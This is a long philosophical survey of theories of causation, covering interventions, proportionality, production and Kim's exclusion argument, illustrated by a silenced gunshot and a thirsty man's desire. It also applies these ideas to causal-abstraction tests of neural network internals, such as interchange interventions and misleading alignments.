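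A real silencer might also slightly change the bullet's speed, or its weight might pull the barrel off line. Fitting it could then affect whether the victim dies in some way other than by making the shot quieter, just as giving a drug can affect recovery through the placebo effect. This probably wouldn't matter for a shot to the heart at close range, because a slightly slower bullet is still lethal.

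A silencer can also change the bullet's path and speed, which at long range could affect whether the victim dies. Even if silencers left the number of deaths unchanged, that would not prove that loudness is irrelevant. Some victims might duck when they hear a bang, so removing the bang would cause more deaths, while the poorer aim would cause fewer, and the two effects might cancel out. An experimenter could compare the silencer with a dummy that affects the bullet in the same way but muffles nothing, much as a drug trial compares a drug with a placebo. Or she could adjust the aim and the powder so that the bullet followed its old path at its old speed.

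Woodward does not require that anyone be able to carry out an intervention. The moon's gravity causes the tides, but any physical process that moved the moon might also disturb the tides directly. He argues that the intervention still counts as possible, because we can use Newtonian theory to work out what would happen if only the moon's pull changed.

This helps with the metal rod that carries heat to a bomb, where Lewis's ranking of worlds failed to rule out electrical conductivity as a cause. We know from physics that the same flow of heat would set off the bomb whatever the rod's electrical conductivity, so that property is not a cause of the explosion.

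### One total, two mixtures

An experimenter can sometimes set a variable to an exact value without specifying what she is doing. Spirtes and Scheines illustrate this in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* with a hypothetical example about cholesterol. Researchers notice that total cholesterol is related to heart disease and recommend changing it. They don't know that the total combines LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it.

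| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

In the example, a fifth of people have high HDL and, independently, two fifths have high LDL. About 48 per cent of the population then get heart disease, as do about 61 per cent of those whose total cholesterol happens to be medium. But *making* someone's total medium could give them a risk of 10 per cent or of 80 per cent, depending on how one does it. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous.

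A randomised trial would not reveal the problem. If the trial used a drug that raised HDL and lowered LDL, it would find a risk of 10 per cent, but the results would not show that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol might be disastrous. Spirtes and Scheines suggest that it would be more honest to give both figures, weight them by how likely each mixture is, or say "Can't tell."

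They also describe a version in which the mixture doesn't matter for heart disease. The risk is 0.1 if the total is low, 0.3 if it is medium and 0.8 if it is high. Setting the total then has a definite effect on heart disease, but still not on another disease in the example, which depends on HDL alone. So whether a manipulation is ambiguous depends on which effect we are asking about.

An experimenter can correct for a silencer's effect on the bullet, but she cannot set total cholesterol without also setting HDL and LDL, because the total supervenes on them. Likewise, if the thirsty man's desire supervenes on his brain state, anyone who intervenes on the desire also has to change his brain state.

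### Baumgartner's objection

Baumgartner, in *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism*, argued in 2010 that Woodward's conditions therefore prevent a supervening property from causing anything that its realiser causes. Applied to the desire, the argument runs as follows:

1. If the desire causes the hand to move, then an intervention on the desire with respect to the movement is possible.
2. Such an intervention must be independent of every cause of the movement that does not act through the desire.
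3. The neural state causes the movement, and it does not do so through the desire, because supervenience is not a causal relation.
4. Nothing can change the desire without changing the neural state.
5. So no such intervention is possible, and the desire does not cause the movement.

Woodward's conditions on interventions apply to every cause of the movement, including causes outside the chosen set of variables, so leaving the neural state out of the set doesn't exempt it from them.

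Baumgartner did not believe the conclusion. He thought scientists rather than armchair philosophers should determine whether mental states can move bodies, and that a valid argument that they can't must have a false premise. Either Woodward's conditions are too strict, or the desire is not distinct from the neural state.

Blanchard gives a good reason to suspect the conditions on interventions. Whether a gun fires supervenes on the states of the particles that compose it, and those particles affect the victim's body. Nobody can change whether the gun fires while keeping every particle the same. Baumgartner's reasoning therefore implies that firing a gun at someone never causes a death. That is hard to accept, whatever one thinks about desires. Blanchard takes it as a deeper problem for Woodward's theory rather than as a refutation of Baumgartner.

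Woodward suggested in a 2008 paper that a causal claim has no clear meaning if no coherent intervention corresponds to it. Baumgartner points out that this would not help anyone who wants to say that the desire moves the hand, because the claim would then be meaningless instead of false.

### Woodward's amended conditions

Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober had already proposed a better answer in 2007. They argued that a test of whether a mental state affects behaviour should hold fixed the common causes of the two, but not the mental state's physical basis. Baumgartner replied that Woodward had not stated his conditions that way.

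Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, also argued that exclusion arguments rest on mistaken assumptions about what we should hold fixed. In the version published in 2015, he made an exception for a variable's supervenience base, the lower-level variables that together settle its value. He indicated the changes without writing out new definitions in full. On Blanchard's reconstruction, the last two conditions on an intervention become:

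- Every causal path from I to Y goes through X or through something in X's supervenience base.
- I is statistically independent of anything that causes Y by a path that does not go through X, unless it is in X's supervenience base.

The definition of a cause changes in the same way, so we no longer have to hold the supervenience base fixed when we test X. Woodward defended the exception by pointing out that scientists don't hold supervenience bases fixed. For example, they wouldn't run a trial that tried to change total cholesterol while keeping HDL and LDL exactly as they were.

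The amended conditions give sensible results for the earlier examples. Suppose someone erases one dot from the picture with a dot in each corner. The picture is no longer symmetrical, and the machine that detects symmetry turns off its lamp. The arrangement of dots also changes, but the amended conditions allow this, so the symmetry is a cause of the lamp being lit.

The exception does not change how we test the loudness of the gunshot. Loudness supervenes on what the air is doing, which does not include the bullet's flight, so we must still hold the flight fixed when we change the loudness. Sosa treated loudness and being a desire alike, but the amended conditions allow only the desire's physical basis to change along with it.

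### Which of the two does the work?

Baumgartner had considered a very similar amendment in 2010 and rejected it. Suppose an experimenter removes the man's desire and his hand stays still. She has also changed his neural state, which might explain the result on its own. The experiment is therefore compatible with the desire and the neural state both causing the movement, and with the neural state alone causing it. No experiment the amended conditions allow could decide between these hypotheses, because every intervention on the desire also changes the neural state. Baumgartner concluded that the amendment makes the desire a cause by definition. The amendment also seems to conflict with Woodward's own slogan, "No causal difference without a difference in manipulability relations."

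A defender of Woodward can use that slogan in the theory's defense. If two hypotheses predict the same result for every possible intervention, then for an interventionist there is no causal difference between them. Someone who insists that only the neural state causes the movement must mean something more by "causes", perhaps a physical process that produces the movement. Baumgartner's reply shows that the amended theory could never convince such a person, which is a limitation, but it doesn't show that the theory is wrong.

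Other defenders have tried to avoid the problem without exempting supervenience bases. They allow a set of variables only if interventions could bring about any combination of their values. This requirement, which Woodward calls independent fixability, keeps the desire and its neural state out of the same set. *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience* (Gebharter and Sekatskaya, 2024) argues that the requirement is not enough.

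Suppose some intervention changes the desire in a permissible set. Replacing the desire with the neural state gives another permissible set, which shows that the intervention also changes the neural state. A similar replacement shows that the neural state causes the movement. The supposed intervention on the desire therefore has a route to the movement that bypasses the desire, so it is not a proper intervention. This argument does not assume that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, so it is also a problem for dualists who think that the mind supervenes on the brain.

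Gebharter and Sekatskaya avoid the argument by weakening supervenience. In their model, a mental state has a probability of 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 or 0, depending on which of four neural states occurs. Something could then change the mental state without changing the neural state.

This would make Sosa's supposition possible, since the same neural event could occur without being a desire. If the hand still moved, the desire would make no difference to the movement, as Sosa feared. If the hand did not move, the neural state would not have been sufficient for the movement. Gebharter and Sekatskaya accept that their proposal can conflict with the principle that physical events have sufficient physical causes, and they suggest that one might give up the principle or hold that mental states affect only other mental states. That is a large revision for the sake of a definition of "intervention", especially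 since Woodward's exception doesn't require it.

More seriously, the exception lets in too many causes. In an example of Blanchard's, a court convicts a defendant only if all three of its judges vote to convict. Voting to convict makes the first judge nervous, because she may have helped to condemn an innocent person. She doesn't know the verdict, so it isn't a cause of her nervousness.

But the verdict supervenes on the three votes, so the amended conditions allow us to change it by changing her vote. If we do, she is no longer nervous, so the verdict counts as a cause of her nerves. The conditions give a similar wrong result for the picture machine if we rewire it to light its lamp whenever the top-left cell contains a dot. Erasing that dot from the corner picture removes the symmetry and turns off the lamp, so symmetry counts as a cause, although the machine checks only that cell.

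This resembles the ambiguity in the cholesterol example. Changing the verdict calms her if we do it through the first judge's vote, but not if we do it through the second's. We could require every way of changing X to have the same effect on Y. The original machine would pass, because its lamp goes out however we break the symmetry, and the rewired machine would fail. For the thirsty man, we would have to ask whether his hand would stay still no matter which change in his brain removed the desire.

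Blanchard considers a related remedy, requiring a cause to be proportional to its effect, neither more nor less specific than the effect needs. Woodward rejects this as a condition on causation, and Blanchard agrees that it would exclude too much. Shots fired at close range do not always kill, so under this requirement "the gun fired" is arguably not specific enough to count as a cause of the victim's death.

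## Proportionality: how specific a cause should be

Stephen Yablo introduced the requirement of proportionality in 1992 and restated it in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*. In the standard example, a trainer has taught a pigeon called Sophie to peck only at red things. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. The target is both scarlet and red, but it seems better to say that she pecked because it was red. "She pecked because it was scarlet" wrongly suggests that she would have ignored a crimson target.

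### Required and enough

Yablo thinks that an effect should require its cause, so that nothing less would have done, and that the cause should be enough, so that nothing more was needed. "Less" here means less specific, as drinking hemlock is less specific than guzzling it. He makes this exact with the counterfactual kind of screening off, in which the effect would still have occurred if one candidate had been present without the other. A cause then has to meet two conditions:

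- It is required: no less specific version of it screens it off from the effect.
- It is enough: it screens off every more specific version of itself.

| Candidate | Required? | Enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The target is scarlet | No, because she would have pecked at another shade of red | Yes |
| The target is red | Yes | Yes |
| The target is coloured | Yes | No, because she would have ignored a green one |

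In the gunshot example, "the loud shot" is too specific a cause of the death. If the shot had occurred without being loud, the victim would still have died, so the shot screens off the loud shot from the death.

This result is about the loud shot as a whole, so it doesn't yet show that the loudness was irrelevant. Suppose the bang had been so powerful that its pressure wave would have killed the victim even without a bullet. The shot would still screen off the loud shot, because a silenced bullet would have killed him too. But the loudness would hardly be irrelevant in the way it is in Sosa's example.

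If we treat the loudness as a candidate cause, it isn't enough for the death, because a blank cartridge is loud and normally kills nobody. The bullet's speed isn't enough either, because a fast bullet can miss. Both properties therefore fail proportionality for the same reason, although speed matters and loudness doesn't. The pigeon example doesn't raise this problem, because scarlet is a way of being red, whereas loudness is not a way of being lethal. To separate loudness from speed, we still have to change each one while holding the other fixed.

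Yablo also considered a stronger requirement, "superproportionality", which would compare loudness with speed directly. It requires a cause to screen off every other candidate and not be screened off by any of them, even if neither is a version of the other. He thought this would eliminate nearly everything. Suppose that each candidate independently has an even chance of screening off any other. The probability that all candidates fail is then 56 per cent with two candidates, 82 per cent with three and 98 per cent with five. Any other chance of screening off makes total elimination more likely. The calculation is crude, but it supports LePore and Loewer's complaint that Sosa's screening condition leaves too few relevant properties.

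The weaker principle also helps defend the thirsty man's desire for water as a cause. His internal state might have moved his hand even if he had grown up with a different liquid, so that state may screen off the desire. Yablo replies that screening off counts against the desire only if the internal state is a less specific version of it. He thinks many desires leave so much open about what is going on inside a person that no internal state sufficient for the action is part of them.

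### Two conditions for making a difference

Proportionality became a direct challenge to Jaegwon Kim's exclusion principle. Kim held that if a property is causally sufficient for an effect, no other property that supervenes on it can cause that effect. The neural state would then exclude the desire. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, answered that a cause has to make a difference, and that sufficiency alone does not guarantee this. On their account, F makes a difference to G if both of these are true:

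- If F were present, G would be present.
- If F were absent, G would be absent.

List and Menzies, unlike Lewis, do not count the first condition as automatically true whenever F and G both occur, because they let the closest worlds include some that differ from ours in unimportant ways. The first condition can therefore exclude causes that are not specific enough, while the second excludes those that are too specific.

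Their example is a drug that cures an illness at any regular dose of 150 milligrams or more. A patient takes 150 milligrams and recovers. "More than 50 milligrams" fails the first condition, because a similar patient who took 100 would have stayed ill. "Exactly 150 milligrams" fails the second, because a patient who took 200 would also have recovered. "At least 150 milligrams" meets both.

List and Menzies apply the same reasoning to experiments on monkeys by Richard Andersen and colleagues, who recorded neurons in a brain region that encodes plans to reach. From these recordings, a program predicted with 67.5 per cent accuracy which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, where guessing would give 12.5 per cent. The signals were averages, and many different sequences of firing can produce the same average. If the monkey's intention corresponds to the average, and one particular sequence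 realises it, then List and Menzies argue that without that sequence another would have realised the same intention, and the monkey would still have reached. They conclude that the intention caused the reaching and the exact sequence did not. The recordings establish only that firing rates predict reaching, and a barometer predicts storms without causing them, so the causal conclusion depends on claims about what would have happened otherwise.

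### When a cause excludes its realiser

This reverses Kim's principle, because here the higher-level property excludes the lower-level one. It does not always do so. Weslake, in *Difference-making, Closure, and Exclusion*, gives a useful example that goes both ways. Someone intends to dial a phone number, and a particular neural pattern realises her intention. She dials, and her hand shakes. In the nearest worlds where she has the intention without that pattern, she still dials, but her hand is steady. Suppose also that the nearest worlds where she has the intention are ones where she has her actual neural pattern. The counterfactuals are then:

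| Supposition | Does she dial? | Does her hand shake? |
|---|---|---|
| She has the intention | Yes | Yes |
| She lacks the intention | No | No |
| She has the neural pattern | Yes | Yes |
| She lacks the neural pattern | Yes | No |

The intention makes a difference to the dialling, but the pattern does not, because she would have dialled without it. List and Menzies call this relation realisation-insensitive, because the effect would still occur after at least some small changes in how the cause is realised. A higher-level cause related to its effect in this way excludes its realiser as a cause. The shaking would not have occurred if the intention had been realised slightly differently, so the intention and the pattern both cause it, and neither excludes the other.

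The third possibility is the one Kim had in mind. If the nearest worlds where she has the intention include some with a different neural pattern and a steady hand, the intention fails the first condition for causing the shaking, and only the neural pattern causes it. So on this account, whether lower-level properties exclude higher-level ones depends on the system, and we cannot settle it by argument alone.

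If the thirsty man's desire is like the intention to dial, Sosa compared the wrong thing with the loud shot. The exact neural state is the better match, because it contains more detail than is needed to move the hand, just as the loud shot contains more detail than is needed to cause the death. Menzies (2015), in *The Causal Closure Argument is No Threat to Non-Reductive Physicalism*, gives the similar example of flipping a light switch quickly. The quick flip is sufficient for the light to come on, but a slow one would have worked too, so only the flipping makes a difference. He accepts that some bodily movements therefore have sufficient physical conditions but no physical cause that makes a difference to them.

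### Which alternatives count?

This argument relies on a claim about which worlds are nearest. Weslake points out that the story about Sophie doesn't tell us how the target came to be scarlet. If her trainer had only a scarlet card and a green one, a target that was not scarlet would have been green, and she would not have pecked. Scarlet would then meet both conditions. But most people would presumably still prefer "because it was red", whatever other cards the trainer had.

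The machine that lights a lamp for symmetrical pictures has the same problem. Suppose that two pictures are closer the fewer cells we have to change to turn one into the other. Nine pictures are one cell away from the picture with a dot in each corner. Eight of them are not symmetrical, but the ninth, which adds a dot in the centre, is. So it is false that the lamp would have been dark without the exact arrangement, and the symmetry excludes the arrangement as a cause. On a four-by-four grid, which has no centre cell, changing any single cell breaks the symmetry, so the symmetry and the arrangement both count as causes. It is hard to believe that what causes the lamp to light depends on whether the grid has a centre cell.

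List and Menzies could avoid this by considering every relevant alternative, not just the nearest. But James Woodward in 2003, and Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober in 2012, noticed a problem with requiring every alternative to make a difference. Weslake illustrates it with a plant that lives if it gets a moderate amount of water but dies if it gets none or too much. Suppose nobody waters the plant and it dies. By this standard, the lack of water did not make the difference between life and death, because overwatering would also have killed the plant. A defender of proportionality could answer that the real cause was that the plant got either no water or too much. But it is odd to say that a neglected plant died because it got either no water or too much.

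Weslake prefers Woodward's weaker requirement that *some* alternative to the cause would have changed the effect. The lack of water meets this requirement because a moderate amount would have saved the plant. The target's being scarlet also meets it because Sophie would have ignored a green target, so red and scarlet are both causes of her pecking. On this view, a higher-level cause does not generally exclude its realiser as a cause.

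Laura Franklin-Hall objected in 2016 that Woodward's version of proportionality depends too much on which variables we choose. His version asks whether changes in the cause line up with changes in the effect. If the only options are scarlet and cyan, Sophie pecks only at scarlet, so scarlet lines up perfectly with pecking. Likewise, if the only options are a loud shot and no shot, the loud shot lines up perfectly with the death. The loud shot becomes too specific only when we add a silenced shot to the options.

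Franklin-Hall argued that requiring the list to cover every possibility leads to explanations so general that they are almost uninformative. For instance, "something lethal happened to him" corresponds more closely to the victim's death than "someone shot him", since he might have died of poison. Proportionality therefore has to be combined with an independent account of which variables are reasonable. Scientists usually have views about that, but they don't get them from proportionality.

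### Causation or explanation?

Blanchard's worry that proportionality would exclude too many causes also applies to causes that are too specific. Socrates died because he drank hemlock, but he might well have died if his jailers had given him another poison. Neil McDonnell argued in 2017 that replies to Kim should not rely on proportionality. The hemlock example supports him, because a condition that keeps desires as causes by excluding their neural realisers also excludes many causes that everyone accepts.

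Brian McLaughlin suggested a milder reading, quoted in Schroer's *Can determinable properties earn their keep?*, on which proportionality is "a pragmatic constraint on explanation". Schroer adds that examples like Sophie's cannot show more than this without an account of what causation is. Weslake develops a similar view. "The target was scarlet" and "the target was red" both name causes, but the second is a better explanation because we learn more from it about when Sophie would peck, it covers more situations, and it would remain true if the shade changed. Speakers prefer it for those reasons, and a listener who hears "because it was scarlet" naturally infers that other shades would not have worked.

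Weslake prefers this reading mainly because of its consequences for exclusion. He distinguishes Kim's principle, that a *sufficient* lower-level property excludes a higher-level cause, from a second principle, that a property and its realiser can never both be *causes* of the same effect. He thinks ordinary science counts against both, because it gives us good evidence that every caused event has a sufficient physical condition and that some events also have higher-level causes. If causally sufficient conditions are causes, those events have causes at both levels. List and Menzies agree that both principles are false, but they think the second fails only in unusual cases, such as the shaking hand, so in the usual case they have to deny that the sufficient physical condition is a cause.

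Menzies has an argument for denying it, taken from the philosopher Wesley Salmon. A man takes contraceptive pills and does not become pregnant. Taking the pills, like the barometer's fall, is sufficient under the laws of nature for what follows but plainly irrelevant to it. The example is less damaging to Weslake, who requires that some alternative to a cause would have led to a different effect. No alternative to the pills would have made the man pregnant, whereas many other neural patterns would have left the phone undialled.

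The gunshot example also gives some support to Weslake's reading, which allows "the loud shot killed him" to be true but misleading. This is close to Sosa's own view of the loud noise. Under that reading, proportionality alone is not enough to show that a desire does something its neural realiser does not.

### Swapping the internal states of a network

Researchers face a similar choice of level when they describe a neural network. A network processes its input in layers, and the output of each layer is a long list of numbers called a hidden state. In principle, these numbers account for everything the network does. But researchers often want to know whether the numbers realise some simpler algorithm, as firing neurons might realise an intention. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, sets out a theory for testing this. The paper compares studying a modern network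 to studying the weather or an economy, where a few large-scale variables stand in for a great many small ones.

Suppose a network receives four items and has to answer whether the first pair and the second pair are alike in one respect: either both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm for this task works out whether the first pair matches, then whether the second pair does, and finally compares the two answers. To test whether the network uses this algorithm, a researcher first guesses which part of the hidden state holds the answer about the first pair. She then runs the network on two inputs:

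- The base input is A, A, B, C. The first pair matches and the second does not, so the correct output is "no".
- The source input is D, E, F, F. Its first pair does not match.

She takes the part of the hidden state that supposedly holds the first answer, copies it from the source run into the base run and lets the network finish. If her guess is right, the network proceeds as if neither pair matched, and its output changes to "yes". The swap is a kind of activation patching in which the algorithm determines the exact result to expect. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) defines the usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, as the proportion of input pairs for which the network's output after a swap agrees with the algorithm's.

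This resembles List and Menzies's two conditions. If the source's first pair also matches, the swap replaces one realiser of "match" with another, so the output should stay the same. If it does not match, the output should change. A high score over many pairs therefore suggests that the network's output depends on whether the pair matches, not on the exact numbers that realise the match.

The difficulty is deciding which part of the hidden state to swap. This choice is called an alignment. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can agree under corresponding interventions without this showing where in the network each variable is. Often no single neuron corresponds to a variable. Distributed alignment search therefore leaves the network unchanged and trains a rotation of its hidden state to find a few directions that give the right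 outputs when swapped. A rotation describes the same state using different axes, much as a position on a map can be described by "north-east" instead of "north" and "east".

### An alignment for any algorithm

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction limits researchers to rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if an alignment can be any reversible map, however complicated. They proved that any algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with any network that meets these assumptions:

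- The set of possible inputs is countable.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden states, in every layer.
- Every layer has hidden states that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough room to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The proof relies on the hidden state still containing all the information in the input. A flexible enough map can therefore extract any variable the algorithm uses, even if the network never uses that variable. After a swap, the map can in effect carry out the algorithm itself, by sending the altered state to whichever hidden state produces the output the algorithm requires.

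The experiments tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. On the matching task, rotations and similar linear maps scored much lower in the third layer of a small trained network than in earlier layers. Researchers might take this drop as evidence about where the network computes the two answers, but it disappeared with a complicated non-linear map, which scored nearly perfectly in every layer. The most complicated map also scored over 80 per cent on an untrained network with random weights.

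Sutter and colleagues then tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks whether the giver was named first or second, and outputs the other name. Non-linear maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. They also aligned it, less accurately, with the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can already solve the task.

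The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map gave nearly perfect scores throughout training, and also before it began. The scores of linear maps roughly followed the model's improvement on the task, and approached perfect only when the model was fully trained. This is a good practical reason to prefer linear maps, although the researchers said they couldn't formally justify that intuition.

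The complicated maps had limits. One algorithm for the matching task, which stores the first item, scored about 50 per cent with every kind of map. The researchers suspect that their maps were not powerful enough. More importantly, a map trained on sentences with one set of names scored low when tested on another set. It had learned something about particular names instead of a general way to find the algorithm's variable. Testing on new names would therefore catch some false alignments, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a false alignment will pass such a test.

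The problem is much like Franklin-Hall's, because if we may define the higher-level variable however we like, we can always find one that lines up with the effect. The obvious remedy, restricting alignments to linear maps, has some support. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) noted that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that realises a causal variable non-linearly, though smaller networks trained on special tasks seem to contain non-linear representations.

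### A linear alignment can also mislead

A follow-up, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026), weakened the case for that remedy. It described how a linear map can combine two unrelated directions in a hidden state, one along which two kinds of input differ and one that changes the output. Swapping along the combined direction makes it look as if the difference in input controls the output.

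Their thought experiment uses a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. Suppose someone adds a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female but connects to nothing later in the model, so it has no effect, like Elliot's shadow hammer. An alignment can still combine this neuron with the direction that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Copying the combined direction from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then changes "is" to "are", as if the verb form depended on the subject's gender.

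A silencer with a hidden catch that unloaded the gun would be misleading in the same way. The victim would survive when the gun was quiet, but only because it was unloaded, so the test would violate Woodward's third condition on interventions.

Sutter and colleagues found such combinations in real models without adding any neurons. They used a rotation followed by a linear transformation of two dimensions, which is only slightly more flexible than a rotation alone. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, this was enough to make a subject's gender appear to control the number of the verb. That is not a serious account of English grammar, so it is a useful test of the method.

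The second case is more worrying, because researchers had already proposed the feature as a plausible part of how a model adds. To work out 27 + 64, people add 7 and 4, write down 1 and carry 1 to the tens. If a model does the same, replacing its "carry" state with one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change its answer from 91 to 81. The researchers found a linear alignment in Llama 3.1 8B that produced this kind of change. But the direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. They could also use the carry information to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which doesn't happen in ordinary addition. By contrast, when they aligned the model's genuine treatment of singular and plural subjects, the corresponding directions were not at right angles and could coincide.

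Removing the two dimensions that the carry alignment used lowered the model's accuracy on two-digit addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1 per cent on average. So the model hardly needs those dimensions to add, even though swapping them can control its answer. The small drop isn't conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

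## Production: what physically brings the effect about

Production is causation understood as a physical process or power that brings the effect about. Many philosophers suspect that any account of causation based on what would have happened otherwise will count some things as causes that did not produce the effect. The victim of a shooting would have lived if a meteorite had struck the gunman first, but the bullet killed the victim, and the absence of a meteorite did nothing. Similarly, swapping the "carry" directions in Llama changed the model's answer, although the model hardly used them to add.

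Hall (2004), in *Two Concepts of Causation*, gives the best-known case for treating production as a relation of its own. He argues that "cause" covers both production and dependence of the kind Lewis defined. Three principles hold of production:

- Transitivity: if c produces d and d produces e, then c produces e.
- Locality: an unbroken chain of causes through space and time links a cause to its effect.
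- Intrinsicness: the causal structure of a process depends on the process itself and the laws of nature, not on what is going on elsewhere.

All three conflict with the claim that dependence is enough for causation. In Hall's example, Suzy is flying a bomber to its target while Billy, her escort, shoots down an enemy pilot hundreds of miles away. If Billy hadn't, the enemy would have shot Suzy down, so the bombing depends on Billy's shot. This is double prevention, because Billy prevents something that would have prevented the bombing.

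No chain of events runs from Billy's shot to Suzy's bombs, so if the shot caused the bombing, it did so at a distance. Whether the bombing depends on the shot also varies with facts that seem irrelevant to it. If the enemy's base had been about to order him home, the same shot would have made no difference to the bombing. Finally, the enemy was in the air only because his alarm clock woke him that morning. Billy's shot depends on the alarm and the bombing depends on the shot, so by transitivity the alarm helped to cause the bombing. But the alarm only created a threat to the bombing, which Billy then removed.

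Hall concludes that Billy's shot is a cause in the sense of dependence but not in the sense of production. He thinks production is the more central notion, because people hesitate to call Billy's shot a cause but don't hesitate when someone's rock breaks a bottle. He keeps dependence because we rely on it in explanations and decisions, and because he sees no other way for an absence to be a cause. He admits he has not shown that causation divides into exactly these two kinds.

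His tentative analysis of production gives the right result for the barometer. A set of events at one time is sufficient for a later effect if the laws guarantee the effect when those events occur and nothing else does. It is minimally sufficient if no smaller part of it is sufficient. In simple cases, where only one set is minimally sufficient, its members are the producers. Low pressure would bring a storm without any barometer reading, while a falling barometer on its own would not, so only the pressure produces the storm. If the bang and the bullet's flight are separate events, the same reasoning excludes the bang as a producer of the death. But if they are one event, as Sosa assumed, the analysis implies only that the shot produced the death and doesn't distinguish the shot's loudness from its speed.

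### Following the process

Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe tried to say what production is in physical terms. They started by distinguishing real processes from things like shadows. If someone turns a laser quickly enough, the spot it casts on a distant wall can move faster than light. This doesn't violate relativity, because nothing travels along the wall with the spot. As Hitchcock (1995) explains in *Salmon on Explanatory Relevance*, a filter in front of one part of the wall dims the spot there, but the spot doesn't stay dim as it moves on. A baseball scuffed with sandpaper does stay scuffed. In 1984 Salmon therefore defined a causal process as one that can transmit a mark.

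Shadows can sometimes keep marks too. If an overhanging branch dents the roof of a moving truck, the truck's shadow changes shape and keeps the new shape. Salmon (1997), in *Causality and Explanation*, gave up the mark criterion partly because of such cases and adopted a version of Dowe's theory, which uses conserved quantities such as energy, momentum and electric charge. On this version:

- A causal process is the path through space and time of an object that transmits a non-zero amount of a conserved quantity at every moment.
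- A causal interaction is a meeting of such paths in which the objects exchange a conserved quantity.
- An object transmits a quantity between two points if it has a fixed amount of it all the way, without any exchange of that quantity in between.

A shadow has a size, a shape and a speed, but no energy or momentum of its own. Elliot's shadow hammer therefore fails the test, no matter how regularly a clang follows its blows.

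### The chalk on the cue ball

Hitchcock objected that a complete map of processes and interactions still leaves out which properties matter. Suppose a pool player chalks her cue and strikes the cue ball, leaving a blue spot on it. The cue ball hits the eight ball, which drops into a corner pocket. A map of these movements and collisions doesn't explain why the cue ball's momentum was relevant and its blue spot was not. The mark criterion doesn't distinguish the two, because the stick gave the ball both and the ball carried both to the collision. Requiring a conserved quantity excludes the blue spot but still admits the cue ball's electric charge and angular momentum, which Hitchcock takes to be irrelevant to where the eight ball ends up.

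An eight-gram bullet travelling at 350 metres per second carries about 490 joules of energy, while the sound waves that reach the victim deliver at most a few hundredths of a joule. Both interact with his body, so the theory connects both to his death, which is the silencer problem again. Dowe discusses a similar objection in which light falls on a billiard ball just as another ball strikes it. The light exchanges a little energy with the struck ball and so becomes part of the interaction.

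The size of such an exchange of energy is a poor guide to its importance. A murmured order to fire matters far more than the bang, even though it delivers far less energy to the gunman's ear than the bang delivers to the victim.

The best reply from within the theory is to follow the particular quantity that makes up the effect. The eight ball rolled towards the pocket because it gained momentum in that direction. Momentum is conserved, so the cue ball lost whatever the eight ball gained, and neither charge nor colour enters the calculation. Salmon made a related point when he said that the new theory, unlike the old one, specifies what processes transmit. He used momentum to explain why a baseball breaks a window when the air molecules that constantly strike it do not.

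This works for billiard balls because the effect is itself a change in motion. Death is not a conserved quantity, so a bullet can't transfer it to the victim. We could trace the death through smaller steps, from the bullet's momentum to the torn tissue to the loss of blood, but many details of the wound make no difference to whether the victim dies, and we can't tell from the physics which ones do.

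Salmon accepted Hitchcock's criticism and concluded that an explanation needs both a connecting process and statistical relevance, meaning that the cause changes the probability of the effect. The players' shouts reach the window at the same moment as the baseball, but windows seldom break when only shouts reach them. Likewise, the bang reaches the victim, but people at shooting ranges regularly hear such bangs without dying.

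Statistics alone would not be enough to identify what produces an effect. In an example Salmon took from Ellis Crasnow, a woman finds fresh coffee and a visiting colleague at her office whenever she catches the seven o'clock bus. Catching the bus meets some of Reichenbach's conditions for a common cause of the coffee and the colleague's arrival, but no process runs from the bus to the coffee pot. The real common cause is an appointment her secretary made by telephone the day before.

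Salmon's combination is sensible, and Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, similarly finds that no single account of causation is complete but that some can complement each other. Salmon's combination does concede Hitchcock's main point, though. The physical connections show which factors could have contributed to the effect, and a separate test of difference-making is needed to choose among those factors' properties.

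### Kim's exclusion argument

The idea of production has been most influential in the debate about desires, through an argument of Jaegwon Kim's. Applied to the thirsty man, it runs:

1. Being a desire is not the same property as any neural property.
2. Every physical effect that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, and that cause is sufficient in virtue of its physical properties.
3. If an event produces an effect in virtue of one sufficient property, it does not also produce it in virtue of another, except in cases of overdetermination.
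4. The movements people make because of their desires are not systematically cases of overdetermination.
5. So the event in the man's brain does not move his hand in virtue of being a desire.

The second premise doesn't by itself rule out the desire as a cause, because an effect with a sufficient physical cause could also have another cause, so the argument needs the fourth premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kim thought systematic overdetermination absurd, and Stephen Schiffer remarked that "it is hard to believe that God is such a bad engineer."

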